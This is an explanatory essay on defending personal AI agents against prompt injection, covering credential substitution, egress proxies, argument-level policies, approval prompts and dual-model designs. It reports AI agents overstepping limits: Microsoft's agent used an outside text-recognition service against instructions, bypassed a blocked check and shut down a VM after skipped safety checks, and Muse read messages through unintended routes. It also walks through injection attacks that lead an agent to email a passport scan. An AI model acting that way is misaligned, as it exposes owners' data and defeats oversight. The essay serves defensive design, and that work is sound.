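Substitutes protect only the credentials that designers know about. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's password or key in a code repository, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This left the secret in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing old credentials. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model, but it can remove only secrets it recognises.

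Inboxes contain many secrets of this kind. An agent that can read the inbox can read the password-reset links and one-time login codes that arrive there. The airline's confirmation also contains a secret, the booking reference, which often lets anyone who knows the passenger's surname change the booking. The agent needs that reference to check the owner in, but a designer could store it outside the sandbox, like the passport number, and insert it only in requests to the airline. The passport scan is harder to protect this way if the agent has to read it.

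### One supervised exit

The substitution works only if every request passes through the proxy, which makes the proxy a natural place to control where data goes. Engineers usually set it to deny by default, so the sandbox can contact only destinations that a policy permits. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a commercial version with lists of allowed and forbidden destinations, which operators can set separately for each sandbox. This version can also decrypt web traffic. Without decryption, a proxy can usually tell which server a request is for but cannot read the request or insert a real token.

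In one example from Microsoft, its agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet and read the reply. The agent did this despite instructions not to, and the network didn't block the request. The picture was a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data. Denying outgoing traffic by default blocks such a request even if the agent attempts it.

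Muse's exit to the internet, the Sentinel, runs on the owner's VM, outside the container. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises an outgoing action and asks the owner if there is none. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that it can also block the action. Owners can grant reading and writing separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

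The protection this gives depends on whether code or a model makes the decision, since an attacker can try to mislead a model. Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests a model, but matching actions to policies seems better suited to ordinary code. It may use both. For such combinations, NVIDIA advises using a risk score only to reduce what an agent may do. A classifier can then block an email it rates as suspicious, but a harmless rating cannot grant extra access.

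The exit must also be the only way out. Microsoft found that its agent could sometimes carry out a blocked action through a channel that bypassed the check, and has since closed that gap. Data can also leave from outside the sandbox. In EchoLeak, the app displaying Copilot's answer contacted the attacker's address, so a proxy around the agent alone would have missed the request. A designer has to apply the same policy to the display app or stop it from loading outside images.

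### What went wrong after Muse's launch

Meta opened its bug bounty for Muse to the public on launch day, after a private programme. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. These payments encourage outsiders to try adaptive attacks. Within weeks of the launch, an outside researcher used the programme to report a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's VM (Reuters, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*, 2026).

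Other problems arose in the software around the VM. Muse has phone and Mac apps that hold permissions on the owner's devices. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in the Mac app. Malicious software already running on the Mac could change a hidden setting, redirect the app's dictation traffic, and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta removed the setting within a day. Muse's design hides the owner's other credentials from the agent, but it does not protect the owner's Muse login from malware on a laptop.

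In October, researchers accessed 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, some containing internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). A month later, researchers found a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*).

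Meta employees have also reported unwanted actions by Muse since its launch, in more than two dozen internal posts that Paul (2026) reviewed for the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Muse reminded one employee to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though the employee had not knowingly given it access to Signal. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which contain the text of incoming messages.

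Reuters reproduced this access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On Android, Muse took the messages from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility settings. Both routes bypassed the tool owners are supposed to use to connect services. Meta called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Both accounts can be true, since the owner may have granted a permission during setup without realising that it covered every app that sends notifications.

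Other posts raise the more serious possibility that data crossed from one owner's VM to another's. An employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides received two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. Others received messages about childcare requests and product orders that were not theirs. Meta said that the model had made up many of these messages and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. The isolation between owners failed somewhere if the balances belonged to another customer, but it may have held if the model invented them. The posts are therefore weak evidence about the VMs, but good evidence that an owner often can't tell leaked data from invented data.

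Isolation is still worthwhile despite these incidents. Engineers can find and remove a faulty app setting for everyone, as Meta did in a day, whereas nobody knows how to remove a model's susceptibility to planted text. But a promise that each agent runs in its own secure VM covers only the VM, so the owner's phone, laptop and shared links need their own protections.

### The passport scan leaves by the front door

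Suppose the flight assistant has all three protections, they work as intended, and the owner has given it standing permission to send email. The planted text could ask for several different things:

| Request in the hostile email | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send the attacker the email password or token | The agent has only a substitute, which is useless elsewhere |
| Upload the passport scan to an unfamiliar website | The exit blocks it, because no policy allows that site |
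| Read the files of another customer's agent | The VM prevents it |
| Email the passport scan to the attacker | The email goes out |
| Tell the sister that the flight leaves on Saturday | The email goes out |

The proxy lets the email with the passport scan through because it looks much like the email to the sister. Both are requests to the owner's mail provider, which is an allowed destination. Both carry a valid substitute token and request an operation the agent may perform, so the proxy inserts the real token into each. Limiting the substitute token to one destination doesn't help, because both requests go to the same mail server. The attacker's address is inside the message, where only a rule about recipients would catch it.

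Microsoft had a comparable failure without an attacker. It had told its agent to run five safety checks before shutting down a VM. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. The shutdown was wrong even though the agent had the authority to do it and had not stolen a credential or escaped its isolation. NVIDIA likewise warns that infrastructure can correctly enforce a mistaken policy.

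Muse normally asks its owner before it sends an email, which gives the owner a chance to notice the attacker's address. The owner can also let Muse read mail but not send it. This prevents Muse from emailing the passport scan to the attacker, but also from emailing the sister her flight details.

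## Writing the rules for what the agent may do

The proxy in the flight errand checked only which server each request was going to, so it could not distinguish the email to the sister from the email to the attacker. A check that reads the whole tool call, including the recipient, can tell them apart. The rules for this check are called the policy, and ordinary code applies them to each call the model proposes before the harness runs it.

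### A policy for the flight errand

A policy is a test. Its input is a proposed action: the tool, its arguments (such as a recipient or a file name) and sometimes what the agent has done so far. Its output is allow, deny or ask the owner. A small policy for the errand might look like this, with the code using the first row that matches:

| Proposed action | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search or read the inbox | None | Allow |
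| Open a file | It is the passport scan | Allow |
| Submit details to a website | The site belongs to an airline on a fixed list | Allow |
| Send an email | It goes only to the sister's saved address and has no attachment | Allow |
| Send an email | Every recipient is in the address book | Ask |
| Anything else | None | Deny |

If the model proposes a call to email the passport scan to the attacker, the call matches only the last row and the code denies it, however persuasive the planted text was.

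The same policy can also block the errand itself. Suppose a regional partner operates Friday's flight, and the airline's genuine confirmation sends passengers to the partner's website to check in. That website is not on the list, so the code denies the call. Changing the outcome for unlisted websites to "ask" would let the owner approve the check-in, but the owner would also get approval requests for websites the attacker chose.

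*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, discusses a very similar rule that lets the agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for an owner who books through a specialist travel service, and too loose for one who never wants the agent to share passport details. A developer can't write one version that suits both, so it matters who writes the rules and how much they know about the owner and the task.

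### Account permissions and the smallest sufficient set

Most online accounts already come with rules, written by the service, for what an app may do. OAuth is the standard that lets an owner connect an app to an account without giving the app the password. The app gets a token with one or more scopes, each covering a group of operations, such as reading mail or sending it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a whole kind of operation, although a task calls for a particular operation with a particular recipient.

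Scopes can still keep an agent from holding powers it has no use for. This is the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its present task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that calculates this access:

1. MiniScope takes from a service's public documentation the operations that each scope covers.
2. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use.
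3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. The owner grants any new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it.
5. Code checks every call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential only to calls that pass.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

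subject to the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it unlocks. Suppose a reading scope unlocks 20 operations, a sending scope 3 and full access 79. The flight errand needs to read and send, so the solver picks the two narrow scopes at a cost of 23. If a planted instruction adds a deletion to the plan, and only full access covers deletion, the owner gets a request for full access in the middle of a check-in. That should look suspicious.

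Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six with more access than their features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features, which needed 32 operations, but requested scopes covering 50, including changing and deleting emails. When leading commercial language models chose the scopes instead of the solver, they found the smallest set in only 70–83% of cases.

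However, "smallest" depends on the measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. Counting operations can also rank scopes oddly. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading public events ranks as broader than one for reading events in general because it unlocks more operations, but an owner concerned about privacy would rank them the other way round. MiniScope also does not try to stop attacks that stay within a granted scope, so once the owner has allowed sending, the passport scan can go to anyone.

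### Rules that read the arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), developed at Berkeley, closes that gap with rules about a tool's arguments as well as its name. For example, a rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the sister. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The model then receives an error message explaining the block, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

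In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Nobody could have written that policy at the start, because the need for Slack became known only when the agent opened Alice's email. Progent therefore has a language model write an initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

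*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A policy change can skip approval only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Adding Slack to the policy needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to one recipient does not. Planted text that fools the policy-writing model can therefore make it request more access, but it can't grant that access without approval. The text can still do some damage by narrowing the policy. For example, it could lead the model to restrict Slack messages to the wrong person, and that change would take effect without approval and block messages to the right person.

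On AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. This test simulated a careless owner who approved every expansion, so the low rate reflects the policy-writing model's judgment more than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests reviewing them would take little effort. But *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy partway through. An owner whose errands depend more on what the agent reads would probably get more approval requests.

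### A policy writer that never reads the mail

Another way to protect the policy-writing model is to keep untrusted content away from it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that does this. For each request, a model writes a new policy after reading only the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the date, folder names and known email addresses. The agent can then read any email, because ordinary code checks its tool calls against a policy written without the email's content. Each rule comes with a short reason that an owner or auditor can check.

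Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks and compared four arrangements, averaging over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbidding every change | 0.0 |

The evaluation also included a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. The agent with no policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. One planted email is too few to estimate an attack success rate, but Conseca distinguished between tasks, which neither fixed policy could do.

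The exception reflects a limit that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. If the owner says "do what my manager's email asks", a policy writer that can't see the email can't tell which actions to allow. The flight errand has a milder version of this problem. The sister's address is in the trusted address book, but the airline's name is in the inbox, so the policy writer has to either allow every recognised airline or have the owner name one.

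A model can also write a bad rule, which the code would then enforce exactly as written. In a sample policy for answering urgent work emails, Conseca's model allowed replies only if their subject line contained the word "urgent", which would block a reply to an email headed "Server down". The policy's pattern for work addresses also lacks an end marker, so it accepts longer addresses that contain the company's domain but could belong to anyone.

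### IronCurtain: from plain English to fixed rules

Few owners could spot that missing end marker, let alone write such a pattern. IronCurtain, an open-source research prototype that the security engineer Niels Provos released in February 2026, lets the owner write the policy in plain English. Provos (2026), in *IronCurtain*, calls this text a constitution. From there the system works as follows:

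1. The owner writes, for example, that the agent may read and write files in a project folder but must ask before uploading anything.
2. A language model translates the constitution into rules, using a library of verified building blocks. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* quotes Provos on the checks that follow. A generator creates test cases to find gaps and contradictions, a verifier compares the rules with the owner's intent, and a "judge" refines them repeatedly.
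3. The agent, working in a sandbox, proposes an action.
4. A trusted process outside the sandbox applies some built-in rules. It denies any access to the constitution or the audit logs, allows work on files inside the sandbox, and rejects unknown tools.
5. The same process applies the owner's compiled rules to each argument separately, and the strictest result wins. If one argument calls for "allow" and another for "ask", the owner gets a question.
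6. Allowed calls go to MCP servers, each in its own sandbox. Denied calls return to the agent with the reason, which may also steer a drifting model back to the task.

The sandbox has two modes. In Code Mode, the model writes short programs that run with no access to files, the network or the computer's settings. They can only call a fixed set of functions, and each call becomes an MCP request. Some agents, such as Claude Code, need to run commands and edit files directly, so Docker Mode puts the whole agent in a container with its own file system and no network. The container can communicate only with the trusted process and with a proxy that carries requests to the language model and swaps a fake key for the real one.

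IronCurtain also has an automatic approver, which is off by default. When the rules require asking the owner, a model first checks whether the owner has already requested that specific action. "Push my changes to origin" counts as approval for uploading code to that destination, but "go ahead" does not, so the question still goes to the owner. The approver sees only the owner's words and a cleaned-up description of the action, and it makes a single decision with no further conversation. This leaves an attacker little room to influence it, though Provos accepts that it may sometimes approve the wrong action.

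Once IronCurtain has compiled the rules, a hostile email can't change them. The weak point is translating the owner's instructions into rules, because models do much of that work and Provos reports no figures for how often the rules match what the owner meant. For example, "The agent may email my family" could compile to two addresses or to everyone who shares the owner's surname. The first release could not have run the flight errand because it covered files, code repositories and the web, but not email.

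### Who sends what to whom

All these systems need someone to decide which disclosures are acceptable. Many researchers turn to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the information ethics scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises it, each setting has its own norms for who may receive the information people share there, in what form and for what use. A disclosure violates privacy when it breaks those norms, so sending sensitive text is not a violation in itself.

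The theory describes a disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent who asks an assistant to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack. Sending them is ordinary business if the coworker handles that client's case and probably a breach otherwise, but the assistant can't tell from the request which is true.

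A permission such as "may read health records" doesn't specify which information the agent may share or with whom. An agent booking an operation should send the clinic a list of the owner's medicines. An airline may need a doctor's note that the owner is fit to fly, but not the owner's psychiatric history. An employer may be entitled to the dates of an illness but not the diagnosis. The records may also include those of the owner's child, who has a separate interest in them. Granting the permission makes all these disclosures possible, including the improper ones, and refusing it prevents the agent from sending the clinic the list of medicines.

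The conditions matter even for everyday facts. Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report from September 2026 that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer turned up at the house. Sellers often give buyers their addresses, but they expect to choose when.

AirGapAgent, which Google researchers published in 2024, was an early attempt to build the theory into an agent. It used a language model to select the personal data a task needed and gave the agent only that data. For the flight errand, the agent would get the passport number but never see the health folder, so no planted instruction could make it leak the folder. Shi and colleagues note that AirGapAgent controlled which data the agent received but did not prevent other harmful actions. For example, the agent could still send the passport number to the wrong place.

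*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) extends the theory from what an agent may disclose to whether it should act at all. The extended theory could cover the false departure time, which has passed every check so far. The airline, unlike a stranger, is entitled to announce a schedule change, so the agent should not act on the stranger's email. Applying that rule requires a reliable way to tell who sent each claim.

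*Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a workshop report co-authored by Nissenbaum, takes up the same programme. Google Research announced it in October 2026. According to a Korean-language summary by the developer community PyTorchKR (2026), the 116-page report proposes a "contextual policy engine" that checks each action before it runs. The report also lists 51 open problems and gives no performance figures. These problems arise because a more useful agent needs more data and authority, which conflicts with least privilege.

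*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the norms may be hard to identify in advance, because one instruction can take an agent through several settings. "Check me in and send my sister the details" involves a business transaction and a family conversation, which have different norms. Researchers also disagree about whether the theory needs to be revised for agents or only applied in a new way.

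### Exact enforcement of the wrong rule

Xiang and colleagues show how a reasonable rule can be both too strict and too loose. The rule allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's request and may see all the payment details. If a user says "pay the bill from this company", the account details may appear only in the invoice, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If another user says "pay Joe back for the flowers", Joe meets both conditions, but the agent looks up the price on the web, where planted text can inflate it. The rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so the code approves the overpayment.

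Xiang and colleagues conclude that policies often have to change during a task, which creates an opening for attackers. A model that rewrites the policy after reading a hostile email may loosen it as the email suggests. Xiang and colleagues and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) both criticise Progent for this. Neither criticism accounts for Progent's solver check, which requires approval before the policy can be loosened. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the update process while automatically approving every request, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. However, three attacks are a small sample, and attackers beat many other defences once they had time to adapt.

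Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model judging a change should never see the raw email, only a structured summary such as "add permission to submit a passport number to this website, for check-in". An attacker could still choose the website but would have far less room to argue for it.

The code that enforces a policy can have faults too. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems they reviewed had mathematically verified enforcement code, and only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT normally needed permission to open Gmail, but its agent mode reached Gmail through a remote browser that users could not set permissions for.

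Several of these designs depend on the owner to catch what the rules miss. Progent reached its 0% result by assuming a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. Real owners may be less careful, especially if frequent approval requests wear them down. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, owners had to confirm 18% to 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were.

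## Asking the owner for approval

When a policy's outcome is "ask", the harness holds the tool call and asks the owner whether to allow it, since the owner may have information that the rules and the model lack. Owners have limited patience for these questions, so a designer has to choose carefully which ones to ask and show the owner enough information to answer them.

### When to stop and ask

Asking the owner for approval is usually worthwhile before the agent takes an action that the owner can't undo, that gives private data to someone new, or that the owner's request doesn't clearly cover.

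Bank transfers and permanent deletions are hard to reverse. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a guide to its personal agent Grok Bot, warns that an approval "does not reverse work already completed". Designers can avoid some approval requests by making actions reversible. An agent that moves emails to a trash folder for thirty days needs less supervision than one that deletes them outright.

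In the flight errand, the agent hardly needs to ask before giving the passport number to an airline that already has it. But if the confirmation sends passengers to a regional partner's website, the partner is a new recipient, and a fixed list of airlines may not include it. The owner can check the partner by looking at the ticket or phoning the airline.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user's ambiguous request for the programming agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The flight errand is also ambiguous if the owner has two sisters. Such ambiguity also limits designs that fix the agent's plan in advance.

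### What the request should show

Ordinary code should build the approval request from the tool call, so that the owner sees something like "Email to an address you have never written to. Attachment: passport scan." If the model writes the request itself, planted text that has led it to propose emailing the passport scan to the attacker can also shape the wording. The model could then ask "Shall I send your travel documents to the airline?", and the owner will approve because this sounds like part of the errand.

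The owner's answer should bypass the model too. If the owner types "yes" into the chat, the model has to infer which call that approves, and a prompt injection may cause it to pick the wrong one. With a button that only the owner can press, the harness can tie the approval to one exact call and ask again if the recipient or attachment changes. This guarantees that the harness runs only what the owner approved, but the owner may still approve a call without understanding it.

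Grok Bot's approval cards show the proposed operation and its inputs. An accurate card can still mislead the owner if an attacker controls the information the owner checks it against. TechTalks' *How OpenAI’s ChatGPT agent redefines AI capability and risk* (2025) points out that a website could show different information to an agent and to a person. An attack could therefore fool the agent and then the person approving its action.

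A designer also has to decide what happens when the owner doesn't answer, since an incoming email can start the agent while its owner is asleep. In Grok Bot, an approval card from background work expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't happen. The agent's reply to an incoming message stays a draft until the owner presses Send. Not acting without approval is the safe choice when the agent might send a passport scan, but an owner who sleeps through a check-in deadline may lose a seat.

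### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December. A dot looks for work without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules that set the owner's preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. The workspace includes a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. Notebookcheck reports that the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, has its own cookies and doesn't touch the owner's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sessions. An agent that works this way doesn't start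 with access to every account open on the owner's laptop.

Grok Bot also has Custom Rules. According to xAI's guide, the owner describes an action in plain words, such as "reply to emails for me", and chooses "Allow automatically" or "Ask first". If both kinds of rule match, "Ask first" takes precedence, and an "Allow automatically" rule doesn't apply when the automated review finds another reason to stop. xAI cautions that this review relies on a model. The rules are therefore weaker than IronCurtain's, which ordinary code enforces.

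OpenAI has described a separate check in more detail for Codex, its programming agent. When Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, a second Codex agent grades the request. According to OpenAI, the second agent bases its grade on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

Since 2 December, dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) sets out the procedure, which with the password manager 1Password goes as follows:

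1. The dot asks to sign in to a website.
2. The owner picks the saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves.
3. The dot signs in without the password reaching the model.
4. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the site's cookies.

The approval in step 2 covers the login but not what the dot does afterwards. If the owner approves a login to the airline today, the dot may still be signed in when a hostile email arrives next week. An attacker who can steer the dot then doesn't need the hidden password. Microsoft's substitute credentials work only once and for one operation, so they leave much less for a later attack to exploit.

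Other limits apply after the login. OpenAI says the owner must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and that a dot is designed to ask before a payment or booking. Neither limit clearly covers reading the passport details stored in an airline profile. The browser's "Always ask" setting makes the dot ask before it opens each new site, which could stop it from taking those details to a site the attacker controls. OpenAI advises against the "Always allow" setting.

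OpenAI concedes that its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk of an unwanted action, "but they do not eliminate it".

### Whether people read the requests

People ignored security prompts long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an Android app. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption but less than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. People do heed some warnings, and designers can influence which ones.

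Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, although the testers who reached that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

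Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. A command is also harder to read than an email address, so an owner would probably notice a passport scan going to a stranger more often than 13.6% of the time. The drop over a long session is more worrying for personal agents, which may ask for approval every day for years.

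### Whose responsibility it is

Critics object that approval prompts move responsibility from the company that built the agent to a user who may be unable to judge what they are approving. Anthropic makes part of this argument itself, writing that developers using prompts are asked to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. xAI tells owners not to approve an action whose target or effect they can't identify, which is sound advice but still leaves owners to identify both. Meta answered the reports about Muse and Signal by pointing to the permissions people grant, but a company can give that answer even when the owner didn't understand those permissions.

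Defenders reply that only the owner can settle some questions of intent. Anthropic's tests of its automatic check support this. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, a mistake that better danger detection wouldn't correct.

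The critics are right about safety questions, such as whether a command could damage the computer, because the vendor knows more about these than most owners do. But the owner should answer questions about intent, such as whether their sister should receive a copy of a booking. A design that asks the owner mainly about intent uses approvals more fairly and will probably ask for them less often.

### Asking less often

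**Grouping requests.** A harness can present a whole plan for approval instead of asking at each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the plan's quality, but they suggest that people read the plans. For the flight errand, one screen could list the airline's website, the passport number and the message to the sister. However, if the owner approves the plan before the agent reads the inbox, the approval can't cover a partner website that nobody knew about yet. An owner may also overlook one harmful line in a long plan.

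**Remembering answers.** Grok Bot's "Always allow" button saves a rule that lets the agent take similar actions without asking. The rule may cover more than the owner intended. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. Even a narrow rule that always allows emails to the sister would let the agent send her the false departure time without asking.

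**Letting a second model approve.** Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier actions to a reviewing model. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned. A planted email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and neither can the agent's arguments for its own action. IronCurtain restricts its optional approver's input in a similar way.

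The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, which errs towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The reviewer then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. This second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that the review missed from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the person decides.

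Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Having a person review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode allowed.

Trajectory Labs, the firm Anthropic hired to test auto mode against prompt injection, also tested OpenAI's reviewer. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The zero rate for Claude's auto mode is weaker evidence about its reviewer, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode showed that a reviewer can fail against an attack designed for it.

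Auto mode began as a tool for programmers, but in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the flight errand, a reviewer that receives only the owner's messages and the tool calls would have a good chance of stopping the agent from sending the passport scan, since the owner never asked to send it to a stranger. It would have more trouble with the check-in website, because it receives neither the airline's confirmation nor the attacker's email and so couldn't tell which one the address came from.

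The false departure time raises the same problem. The reviewer could notice that the owner asked about Friday's flight and that the message to the sister gives Saturday, but it couldn't check whether the airline had moved the flight. The reviewer could refer the message to the owner, who could look up the flight before the sister makes plans to meet it.

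## Keeping untrusted text out of the agent's plan

Claude Code's auto mode keeps tool results away from the model that reviews the agent's actions, so text planted in an email can't directly persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Other designs also keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions. That model plans the steps of the task before the agent opens the inbox, so no email can add a step later.

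### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes requests from the owner and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools, and designers should assume that it may follow planted instructions. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

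If the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model emits a call to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches and stores the email. It tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
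4. The privileged model emits an instruction to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the owner.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce a strange summary. The controller passes an answer directly to the privileged model only when code can confirm that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

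Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's email address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

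### Six ways to limit an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns:

- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
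- **Plan then execute:** the model commits to a list of tool calls, and what it reads later can change the contents of those calls but not which calls run.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** this is Willison's division between a privileged and a quarantined model.
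- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program that calls the tools and hands untrusted text to models without tools.
- **Context minimisation:** the harness removes the user's request from the model's input once it has served its purpose, so nothing hidden in it can affect later output.

All six make the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because they assume that what an email says should rarely affect which actions the assistant takes or in what order. Later work disputes that assumption.

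They also acknowledge that a fixed plan protects the agent's steps but not the data those steps handle. If an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the owner's boss, text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

### CaMeL and the flight errand

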